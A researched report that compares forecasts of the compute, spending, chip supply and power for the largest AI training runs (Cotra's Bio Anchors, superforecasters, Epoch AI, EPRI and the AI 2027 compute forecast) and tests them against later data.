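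Cotra based her 2040 estimate on company finances. The leading technology companies each held $50–100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times that. They could perhaps borrow up to half their market value, and they would grow if AI progress continued. A company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one transformative project. Cotra guessed that a whole project costs 2–10 times as much as the compute for its final run, which left about $100 billion for the run. She based the 1% ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

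To grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, spending must double every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. Hadshar uses a doubling time of 2.5 years for the whole period from 2025, a reading that Cotra accepted.

In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar about ninefold. Nvidia's newer A100 chip was 2–3 times as powerful as the V100 she had used as a reference, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and utilisation had risen from a third to about a half. She also became less confident about the $1 billion training run, because technology shares had fallen sharply.

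The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, answered similar questions. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar inferred from their answers for 2024 and 2050 that they expected this cost to double every 8.4 years and price-performance to double every 4.1 years. The table applies each set of growth rates to 2025 and 2030.

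| Inputs | Largest run in 2025 | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion × 4 × 10^17 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP | $5.7 billion × 1.6 × 10^18 = 9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Cotra, with 2022 price-performance | $1 billion × 3.8 × 10^18 = 4 × 10^27 FLOP | $5.7 billion × 1.5 × 10^19 = 9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $38 million × 8 × 10^17 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $57 million × 1.9 × 10^18 = 1 × 10^26 FLOP |

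Cotra's original forecast for 2025, made in 2020, is within 20% of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute (5 × 10^26 FLOP). The superforecasters' projection doesn't reach that amount even by 2030.

The 2020 forecast was accurate partly because two errors nearly cancelled. A rented H100 provides 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and at that rate Grok 4's training compute would cost roughly $700 million. By that measure, Cotra set spending too high and price-performance too low. Her figures are in 2020 dollars, so adjusting for inflation widens both gaps slightly. xAI trained the model on its own chips, so the rental price is only a rough guide to what it paid. Cotra also meant her forecast to include undisclosed models, one of which may have been larger than Grok 4.

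The 2022 update to price-performance made the forecast worse by this test, leaving it about eight times too high. Hadshar reached a different verdict on price-performance in 2023, when an Epoch AI estimate was already above both Cotra's figure and the superforecasters'. Such comparisons depend heavily on which costs are counted. Rental prices include electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit, so estimates based only on the purchase price of chips give more FLOP per dollar.

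The forecasts for 2030 differ from the historical trend much more than those for 2025. In Cotra's model, spending grows 1.4× a year after 2025 and price-performance 1.3×, so the compute of the largest run grows only 1.9× a year. If it instead grew 4× a year from Grok 4, it would pass her 2030 value in the second half of 2027 and be more than 50 times that value by mid-2030. No known run had passed Grok 4 by mid-2026, so the slowdown she forecast may still prove right.

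Hadshar attributes the gap between Cotra's forecasts and the superforecasters' to their methods. Many superforecasters multiplied the current training cost by a modest factor, and some argued that costs had held steady at around $10 million for years. Cotra estimated how much a company could raise if it had a strong reason to, then projected a path to that amount. Her approach did far better before 2025, but she assumed the strong reason to spend rather than deriving it.

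### What training runs have cost

Past training costs provide a check on the spending half of the model. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training 45 frontier models (again the running top ten) released up to the end of 2023. They took the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, reduced it by about 28% for each year of age, charged each training run for the chip-hours it used, and added the cost of electricity.

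| Method | Growth in cost per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware spread over its useful life, plus energy | 2.4× | 2.0–3.1× |
| The same, without Google's TPUs | 2.9× | 2.3–3.8× |
| Cloud rental prices | 2.6× | 2.1–3.2× |

The growth rates are more reliable than the individual cost estimates, which could be wrong by a factor of three to five. The most expensive runs were GPT-4 at $40 million and Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Estimates based on cloud prices are about twice as high on average. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within five months of the tournament's close, and its estimated cost exceeded the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. Cotra, by contrast, had overestimated spending for those years, expecting an $80 million run by the end of 2021.

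Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to acquire and that the training run itself cost $40 million. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 is the cost of a run, so the comparable figure is $40 million. A forecaster who used the purchase price instead would conclude that spending had nearly reached Cotra's 2025 level two years early.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training run would cost over $1 billion by 2027. Their growth rate of 2.4× a year covers 2016 to 2023, and costs may have grown faster since then. If the compute of the largest language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, as Epoch AI estimates, and price-performance has improved 1.4× a year, then the cost per run has grown about 3.6× a year. That is probably too high, because chips also gained speed from less precise number formats, which the 1.4× leaves out. This is partly why compute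 grew faster from 2016 to 2023 than 2.4 × 1.4 = 3.4× a year. Both cost growth rates are well above the 1.4× a year that Cotra assumed for spending from 2025.

### Letting investment respond to returns

Cotra's model fixes the spending path in advance, so a developer spends $5.7 billion on a training run in 2030 regardless of how much earlier AI systems have earned. Later forecasting models calculate investment from AI's effect on the economy.

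Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy uses effective compute, which is training FLOP adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. An AI trained with more effective compute can automate more tasks. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describes the resulting feedback loop. Automation's economic impact attracts more investment, which pays for better AI. Automation also speeds up hardware research, which makes compute cheaper, so the same money buys a larger training run.

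Davidson estimated that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. In the median simulation, that increase took three years. It would have taken much longer without feedback. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the Astral Codex Ten blog, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take about seven years.

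The retrospective uses an analysis by John Crox to compare both models with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020–2025. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. Dividing out this algorithmic progress leaves physical compute, which grew 3.6× a year against an expected 2.8×. Over five years, the models underestimated physical compute by about 3.5-fold and effective compute by more than 200-fold, so their dates for transformative AI turned out far too late.

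*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that both models were close on spending and price-performance but left out the growing length of training runs. This omission matters if spending means the purchase of chips, since the same chips perform more computation in a longer run. In Cotra's model, however, spending means the cost of the run, which already rises with its length, so counting length separately would count it twice.

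Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) makes investment part of the calculation. It treats the whole economy as one system in which compute, output and investment determine one another:

1. The chips used for training and the quality of the algorithms set the level of effective compute.
2. As effective compute rises, AI becomes able to do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
3. Companies run the trained AI on more chips, where it does those tasks in place of people, and the economy produces more.
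4. People consume part of the output and invest the rest, some of it in chips, chip factories and AI research.
5. The new chips and better algorithms raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

GATE calculates the amount invested in the fourth step rather than having the user set it. It searches for the investment path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, so high expected returns later justify building more chip factories now. Expanding quickly costs extra, which keeps the economy from switching to chips immediately. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours reviewing the technical report, thought GATE modelled the step from automation income to new chip factories better than earlier work had.

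In a simplified version of the loop, each dollar of AI hardware adds r dollars a year to output, and investors put a fraction s of that back into hardware. If none of it wears out, the stock of hardware grows at a rate of s × r a year. For example, if a dollar of hardware adds 50 cents a year and investors put back 40% of that, the stock grows 20% a year. For reinvestment alone to produce growth of 2.4× a year, s × r would have to be 1.4. Even if investors put all the added output back into hardware, each dollar of hardware would have to add at least $1.40 a year.

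Unless returns are that high, growth at the historical rate needs money from investors who expect large future returns. GATE can represent such investors, but it assumes they foresee the returns correctly. Its result is closer to what an economy should invest, given the assumed effects of AI, than to what companies will invest. The uncertain assumption in GATE is how much automation a given amount of compute will bring, rather than willingness to spend, as in Cotra's model.

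### What a ceiling can and cannot settle

A spending ceiling set as a share of GDP is most informative about the longer term. Lohn and Musser's Apollo figures imply a US economy of about $20.5 trillion, so Cotra's 1% ceiling would have been about $205 billion in 2020 and would reach $275 billion in 2030. On her spending path, the largest run doesn't reach the ceiling until about 2042. Spending that starts at $700 million in 2025 would reach it around 2032 if it grew 2.4× a year, and around 2030 if it grew 3.6× a year. Heim told Fortune that capabilities would "need to be quite good" to justify spending 1% of GDP on one run.

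Once spending reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy. With GDP growing 3% a year and price-performance doubling every 2.5 years, the compute used in the largest training run would double every 27 months. Epoch AI likewise expected the doubling time to eventually exceed the 20 months typical before deep learning.

Cotra's spending ceiling rules out very little over the next year or two. Her model puts the largest training run of 2027 at $2 billion and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If a government raised spending to the ceiling that year, her price-performance would give about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI similarly estimated that a hypothetical US "Manhattan Project for AI" could train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled private chips and spent a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. The more than hundredfold difference between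 Cotra's two figures comes entirely from willingness to spend, and over such a short period, company budgets and chip orders are better evidence of that than the ceiling is.

The assumed spending path also matters over long periods. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model, and its median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The doubling time of spending contributed more to this change than any other input that both Cotra and the superforecasters had forecast. Cotra used single values for such inputs instead of ranges, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this made the model overconfident.

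Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP applies to a single training run, which is a further problem for forecasting aggregate compute. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that R&D compute costs about ten times as much as the final runs. At that ratio, a developer that spent 1% of GDP on its final run would spend 10% on R&D compute, and several such developers could absorb a large part of the economy. Applying the 1% to all frontier developers together is more plausible. They would then have $275 billion in 2030, which would buy 4 × 10^29 FLOP of research compute at Cotra's price-performance. If five developers shared the money equally and each put a tenth of its budget into its largest run, each of those runs would cost $5.5 billion, almost exactly what Cotra's path gives for that year. The agreement is a coincidence, but it means that her seemingly cautious forecast for one run is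 compatible with all frontier developers together spending at her ceiling.

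## Testing a trend against physical limits: Epoch AI's projections to 2030

A developer with enough money for a larger training run still needs chips to run it on and electricity to power them. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether physical supplies would let the largest runs keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The calculation had three steps:

1. Extend the trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Six years of growth at 4.1× a year bring that to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute.
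2. Estimate separately the largest run that power, chip production, training data and communication delays would each allow in 2030.
3. Take the tightest limit as the ceiling and compare it with the trend.

Epoch AI entered uncertain inputs, such as growth rates, as ranges and sampled from them repeatedly in a simulation. The table gives its 80% intervals.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
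|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips. The range for training spread across several sites has its midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which matches the value from extending the trend. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about this size would likely be feasible by 2030.

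### Power, data and delay

US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, of which AI used about 3 GW. Epoch AI expected the total to grow 15% a year, to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would hold a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, into one training run.

An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, and Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to do four times as much work per watt. At that efficiency, 8 GW could power the equivalent of about 19 million H100s. They would perform about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP in six months of 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

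The range is wide largely because AI gets the capacity that remains after other uses. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, about 12 GW would remain for AI. At 30% a year, the upper end of what Epoch AI thought achievable, about 134 GW would remain. Across these two cases, a single run would get from 3 to 35 GW.

A training run drawing 8 GW would have to use data centres in several regions. The data centres would need to synchronise after every batch of training data, which takes about 0.11 seconds around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A 300-day run would have time for 240 million updates, more than enough to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

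For data, Epoch AI used the Chinchilla rule, a finding by DeepMind researchers that a model makes the best use of compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Combined with the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this gives:

training FLOP = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Images, video and repeated passes through the same data could raise the limit well above the trend. Because training compute rises with the square of the amount of data, a fiftyfold uncertainty in tokens means a more than 2,000-fold uncertainty in FLOP.

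Communication delays inside the cluster matter only for much larger runs. A model processes its batches one after another, and within each batch the calculation passes through the layers in order. At every layer the chips spend a few ten-thousandths of a second exchanging results. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so beyond a certain size a run could not finish in nine months, no matter how many chips it used.

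### A hundred million chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that one developer could have enough chips, about 100 million H100e, for a single training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The range of 20–400 million H100e comes mainly from uncertainty about how fast chip production will grow.

In 2024, the bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and production of the high-bandwidth memory itself. Silicon was not scarce, since two million H100s would take only about 5% of the suitable capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. For memory, one analyst firm predicted growth of 45% a year, and the leading manufacturer expected demand to grow 60%. Epoch AI therefore assumed that chip production would grow 30–100% a year,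 and that new chips would also get 44% faster each year.

The following rough reconstruction starts with two million H100s made in 2024 and adds up production through 2029. The last column shows 26% of the total, Epoch AI's central guess for the share going to a single training run.

| Growth in chips made per year | World total | Chips for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96 million H100e | 25 million |
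| 70% | 296 million H100e | 77 million |
| 100% | 606 million H100e | 158 million |

Production growth alone creates a sixfold spread. The 26% share is also uncertain, and Epoch AI put it between 16% and 40%. Epoch AI based its estimate on Google, which seemed to own about a third of the world's AI chips in early 2024, and assumed that a company could devote 80% of its chips to one run. Applying the lowest share to the lowest total and the highest share to the highest total widens the range to 15–242 million, which is close to Epoch AI's own range.

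The 80% figure is derived as follows. If training and serving customers used equal amounts of compute in 2029, and training compute then quadrupled, the ratio of training to serving in 2030 would be four to one. An 80% share is generous for a single run, since Dean estimates that all of OpenAI's training runs together took only 40% of its compute in 2024. A run can, however, take a larger share while it is under way.

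To convert chip counts into FLOP, Epoch AI assumed that a training run lasts two to nine months. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 100 million H100e would take about 130 days to perform 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Because run length varies too, a twentyfold range in chips becomes a fiftyfold range in FLOP.

The study uses the figure of 100 million H100e both for the world's total stock and for the chips available to a single run. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs fewer than 20 million H100e, so the world needs about 100 million if one developer can obtain a fifth of all chips. In the median forecast, 100 million are available to a single run, which implies a world stock of nearly 400 million.

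Growth since 2024 is consistent with the median. If the world's stock grows 2.3× a year from 15 million H100e in January 2026, it will reach about 420 million by January 2030, and 26% of that is 109 million. The world's stock would need to grow only 1.6× a year to reach 100 million by then.

### Limits that move together

Estimating each limit separately can mislead when the limits have common causes. If investors lost confidence, for instance, orders for chips, data centres and power plants would fall together, and relieving one shortage would then achieve little.

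The limits also affect one another. The 100 million H100e in the median chip estimate would need about 43 GW, close to the top of the power range. Developers would be unlikely to order chips they couldn't power, so a power shortage would also lower chip production. Both estimates rely on the same guesses about run length and one run's share of the total. If that share were 10% instead of 26%, both limits would fall by more than half.

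Epoch AI accounted for some of this by correlating the inputs. In the simulation, for example, faster growth in power capacity tends to accompany faster chip production, because the same investment drives both. The published correlations between run length and growth in power or chips are positive, but the stated reason for them, that developers would train for longer when supplies were short, implies that they should be negative. The error may be only in the published table.

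The chance that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible depends on how closely the limits are connected. In a rough calculation, if each range is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, power would allow such a run about half the time, and chips and data about four-fifths of the time each. All the limits together would allow it only a third of the time if they were independent, but about half the time if they rose and fell together. Epoch AI nevertheless called such runs "very likely possible". It justified this mainly by its choice of cautious inputs, which left out synthetic data and any power supply beyond what utilities and analysts already forecast.

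### From feasible to expected

The 2024 study did not try to predict whether developers would pay for such a run, which would require chips costing about $200 billion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, went further and called a continuation of current trends the most likely outcome. Training compute would keep growing 4–5× a year, and the largest models would use 10^29 FLOP by 2030. The report also describes this as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, which agrees only roughly, since 1,000 times Grok 4's compute would be 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

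Epoch AI now thought developers could overcome every technical obstacle until 2030, and considered investment the largest uncertainty. Revenue at the leading AI companies was growing about threefold a year, and their spending plans were large enough to keep compute on trend until 2028. Epoch AI also became more optimistic about data. It thought developers might exhaust public human-written text before 2027, but expected synthetic data or images and video to make up the shortfall.

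Epoch AI was less optimistic about the length of training runs. In 2024 it expected runs to become three times longer by 2030. A year later, it cited reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months and expected future compute growth to come from chips instead.

This makes the compute trend harder to sustain. Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it was under way, and that this capacity would grow 2.3× a year. It thought the largest runs could grow faster than total capacity. But if runs get no longer and their compute grows 4× a year, a single run's share rises from 2.5% to 40% in five years. At 5× a year, the run would need more chips than would exist by then. A one-time switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could halve those shares.

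### From compute to gigawatts

Compute growth does not translate directly into power growth. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, uses a simple formula for the largest training run:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

A run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips to perform the same computation. Chips that do more work per watt also reduce the power needed. With compute growing 4× a year, run length 1.26× and efficiency 1.4×, power grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.27× a year, close to the 2.2× that EPRI measured for 2018–2025.

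| Yearly growth | Past | Forecast to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Energy efficiency | 1.26–1.40× | 1.33–1.52× |
| Run length | 1.26–1.50× | 1.10–1.20× |
| Power of the largest run | 2.2× | 2.2–2.9× |

The lower efficiency forecast is the average of two historical estimates. The higher one also assumes that the move to 8-bit arithmetic doubles efficiency over five years. The most extreme combinations of inputs would give power growth of 2.0× and 3.3× a year. These combinations are rare in the simulation, so its 80% interval is narrower. Its central estimate is 2.6× a year.

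The largest training runs drew about 100 MW in early 2025. Growth of 2.2× a year would bring that to about 4 GW by the start of 2030, and growth of 2.9× a year would bring it to about 16 GW. One more year at these rates would raise the range to 9–46 GW, so the exact date matters. *AI in 2030* projects about 10 GW with growth of only 2.1× a year, which fits the end of 2030 better than the beginning.

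Power grows faster in most of the forecast than it did in the past because EPRI expects runs to lengthen more slowly. This assumes developers would add chips faster to keep compute on trend, but EPRI acknowledges they might accept slower growth in compute instead. If power kept growing at 2.2× a year, with middle values for efficiency and run length, compute would grow about 3.6× a year. After five years, the largest run would use less than half as much compute as it would if growth were 4.2× a year.

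The forecast describes how much electricity developers would want, and Epoch AI warns that the upper end may not be feasible. The forecast's central growth rate gives about 9 GW at the start of 2030, slightly above the 2024 study's estimate of 8 GW for what the largest developer could obtain.

More recent projections of total supply are higher. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, about 60% more than EPRI projected in 2024. If data centres draw half their rated power on average, that share of 2023 US generation is equivalent to 86–162 GW of capacity. The 90 GW in Epoch AI's 2024 study is near the bottom of that range. However, EPRI's scenarios include announced projects, and developers may not build all of them. Local supply could also remain tight. Virginia is already the only state where data centres use more than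 20% of electricity, and *Powering Intelligence* projects that their share there will reach 39–57% by 2030.

EPRI cites a separate forecast by Cottier and colleagues that, in 2030, all training runs together could use about five times as much compute as the largest one. If the largest used 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the total would be 10^30 FLOP. A world stock of 420 million H100e could perform about ten times that in a year, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation. The expected supply of chips could therefore cover the total, even if it proved difficult to assemble enough of them for the largest run.

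### The largest sites

Data centres under construction provide a check on the power forecast. In August 2025, EPRI listed these among the largest sites and plans:

| Site | Power | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis | 300 MW | Operating |
| OpenAI, Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 2026 |
| Amazon and Anthropic, Indiana | 450 MW, later 2.2 GW | 2025, expansion undated |
| Meta, Louisiana | 1.5 GW, later 2 GW or more | End of 2027, then 2030 |
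| OpenAI, United Arab Emirates | 200 MW, later 1–5 GW | 2026, expansion undated |

As of September 2026, the largest operating AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Abilene had therefore not yet reached its planned 1.2 GW.

EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run would draw about 330–490 MW by then, so the biggest site was about twice as large as the forecast required. This comparison makes the forecast look somewhat better than it should, because a site can house several smaller jobs and a new site takes months to produce a model. For a model released in early 2027, the forecast range would be about 480–840 MW, which is still slightly below the capacity of Colossus 2.

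The same site could support a training run large enough to match the historical compute trend. If its chips were as efficient as Nvidia's B200, 946 MW would power about 900,000 H100e. In 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Training compute growing fourfold a year from Grok 4 would reach the same figure in autumn 2026.

The later years are less certain. The low end of the forecast for 2030 is 4 GW, and EPRI listed only one site with a dated plan to reach that size, a campus that OpenAI and Microsoft meant to open in 2028 and expand to 5 GW by 2030. EPRI thought Microsoft might since have pulled out. Without such a site, a 4 GW run would have to combine several smaller sites. The largest runs have also grown more slowly than the sites. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026, and the largest run's compute would have to grow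 about 4.5× a year from then to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by mid-2030.

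## From chip production to one company's training run: the AI 2027 compute forecast

Instead of testing a trend against the supply of chips, Dean's forecast of April 2025 starts from the chip factories. The forecast estimates how many AI chips the world can make, what share of them the leading AI company will use, and how much of that company's capacity will go to training. Multiplying these gives the size of its training runs:

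training FLOP = world stock in H100e × company's share × training share × 10^15 × utilisation × seconds

Later data can test the stock and the company's share separately from the final result, which helps to show where the forecast went wrong.

### How many chips the world can make

Dean splits growth in chip output into the area of silicon produced and the computing power per unit of area. Dean uses area because newer processors are larger. Dean expected Nvidia's main chip of 2027, the R200, to be six times as fast as the H100 but to use 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per unit of area would rise only 2.5-fold in three years, or about 1.35× a year.

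The chip area produced depends on wafers (the silicon discs on which manufacturers print chips), advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected packaging and memory to be the bottlenecks, as Epoch AI did in its 2024 study. AI chips used only about 3% of the most advanced wafer capacity in 2023, so a shortage of wafers would slow growth only after 2027.

Capacity for both grew 2.5-fold in 2024, and suppliers planned to increase it by about 1.6× a year. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double capacity every year. But newer designs are harder to make. For example, manufacturers now have to stack 12 or 16 layers of memory instead of 8. Dean therefore divided the annual doubling by 1.2, which gives about 1.65× a year.

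Combining 1.65× with 1.35× gives growth of about 2.25× a year in computing power.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area produced, in millions of H100-sized chips | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Computing power per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output, in millions of H100e | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at year-end, in millions of H100e | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

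The output row is roughly the product of the two rows above it. The stock is slightly smaller than the running total of output because Dean assumes chips last about four years.

### Who gets the chips

Dean first estimates who will buy the chips, using companies' spending plans. For example, Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumes that 70% of it, or $56 billion, would go to AI servers, up from 55% the year before. That is enough to buy 2.4 million H100e at $23,000 each.

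The AI 2027 compute forecast next assigns the chips to the companies that will use them, whether owned or rented. Its projection for 2027 uses OpenAI as the example of a leading company.

| Share of the world's AI compute in use | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google, frontier AI only | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta, frontier AI only | 4% | 6% |
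| Total | 21% | 65% |

(The figure for xAI is inconsistent. It supposedly uses only its own chips, but elsewhere the forecast has it owning 9% of the world total.)

Dean focuses on the leading company and doesn't give the five developers' total capacity, which is needed for an aggregate forecast. That total would rise from about 1.8 million H100e to 65 million, or 3.3× a year, almost the same as the leading company's 3.4×.

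Growth in these shares can't last long. At 1.5× a year, the five developers would go from 65% to 98% of the world's compute in one year, leaving almost nothing for China or anyone else. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates the same limit with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two had 20% between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Once their share could grow no further, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI infrastructure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

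### From the company's chips to a training run

Dean assumes that the leading company uses 40% of its compute for training runs through 2026. The forecast for Agent-1, the scenario's name for a model trained from July 2025 to February 2026, can be reproduced as follows:

1. The world has 18 million H100e, and the company uses 9% of them, or 1.62 million.
2. Training takes 40% of those, or 648,000.
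3. Eight months is 2.1 × 10^7 seconds. At 30% utilisation, one H100e performs 10^15 × 0.3 × 2.1 × 10^7 = 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP in that time.
4. Together, the 648,000 H100e perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

The same calculation works for most of the other models in the forecast.

| Model | Training period | World stock | Company's share | Training share | Calculated FLOP | Dean's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
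| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 4.1 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 1.8 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | 1.1 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^28 |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | 1.1 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^28 |

The figures for Agent-3 and Agent-4 are additional training on top of Agent-2, not new runs from scratch.

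Using 30% utilisation throughout makes the later figures too high. Dean assumes 35% in pre-training and 20% in post-training, so the average is 29% with the 2024 mix of the two. In 2027, post-training takes 90–95% of training compute, so the average falls to about 21%. At that rate, Agent-3's additional training would come to about 8 × 10^27 FLOP.

The company's total training compute per year grows more smoothly than the compute for its individual models. By Dean's figures, the total rises from 10^27 FLOP in 2024 to 4 × 10^27 in 2025, 1.6 × 10^28 in 2026 and 2.7 × 10^28 in 2027. Growth slows from 4× a year to 1.7× in 2027 because a smaller share of the company's compute goes to training. If the other four developers used the same share of their compute for training, the five together would go from about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2024 to about 9 × 10^28 in 2027.

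The slowdown in 2027 depends on the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems take over the leading company's research that year. Their experiments need a lot of compute, so the share of compute used for experiments rises from 6% in 2026 to 35% at the end of 2027. Dean describes the sections on chip production and distribution as relatively independent of the scenario, and those on compute usage, research automation and training runs as far more conditional on it. But the production forecast still depends on the scenario slightly, because it includes a small gain of about 5 million H100e in 2027 from chips that AI helps to design.

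### How errors carry through

An error in any factor changes the result proportionally. The table shows how Agent-1's 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP changes when one factor varies and the others stay the same.

| Factor | Dean's value | Alternative | Agent-1's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 18 million H100e | 16 million | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| Company's share | 9% | 6%, as for Agent-0 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Training share | 40% | 20%, as for Agent-4 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
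| Utilisation | 30% | 20%, as in post-training | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Length of the run | 8 months | 3 months | 1.5 × 10^27 |

None of these changes alone reduces the result even threefold. All five together reduce it about thirteenfold, to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Errors in growth rates compound. If packaging and memory output both grew 2× a year instead of 1.65×, the factories would produce 21% more chips than forecast after one year and 78% more after three. A chip needs both packaging and memory, so the scarcer one limits production, and errors in the two forecasts don't add together. If memory is the bottleneck, faster growth in packaging doesn't produce more chips.

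### Testing the chip forecast

According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, while Dean had forecast a stock of 18 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* includes chips as soon as they are ready for installation and doesn't subtract old ones. Dean's forecast does subtract old chips, and would also have come to 20 million if it hadn't. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

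The close match is partly luck. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024 and about 13 million added during 2025. Dean started with more, 8.5 million, but forecast only 11 million of new output. Part of the difference in starting stock came from chips that Nvidia didn't make. For 2023, Dean counted 1.2 million H100e from Nvidia and 800,000 from other makers. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 1.1 million from Nvidia and about 190,000 from Google, though they don't cover Amazon or AMD for that year.

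Output grew faster than forecast because more difficult manufacturing did not slow it as expected. Epoch AI puts TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Using the midpoints, average capacity over the year doubled from 2024 to 2025, as Dean expected. Epoch AI also found that newly added computing power grew 2.7× in 2025. If performance per unit of area improved 1.35×, the area produced must have doubled too, without the division by 1.2 that the forecast applied for manufacturing difficulty.

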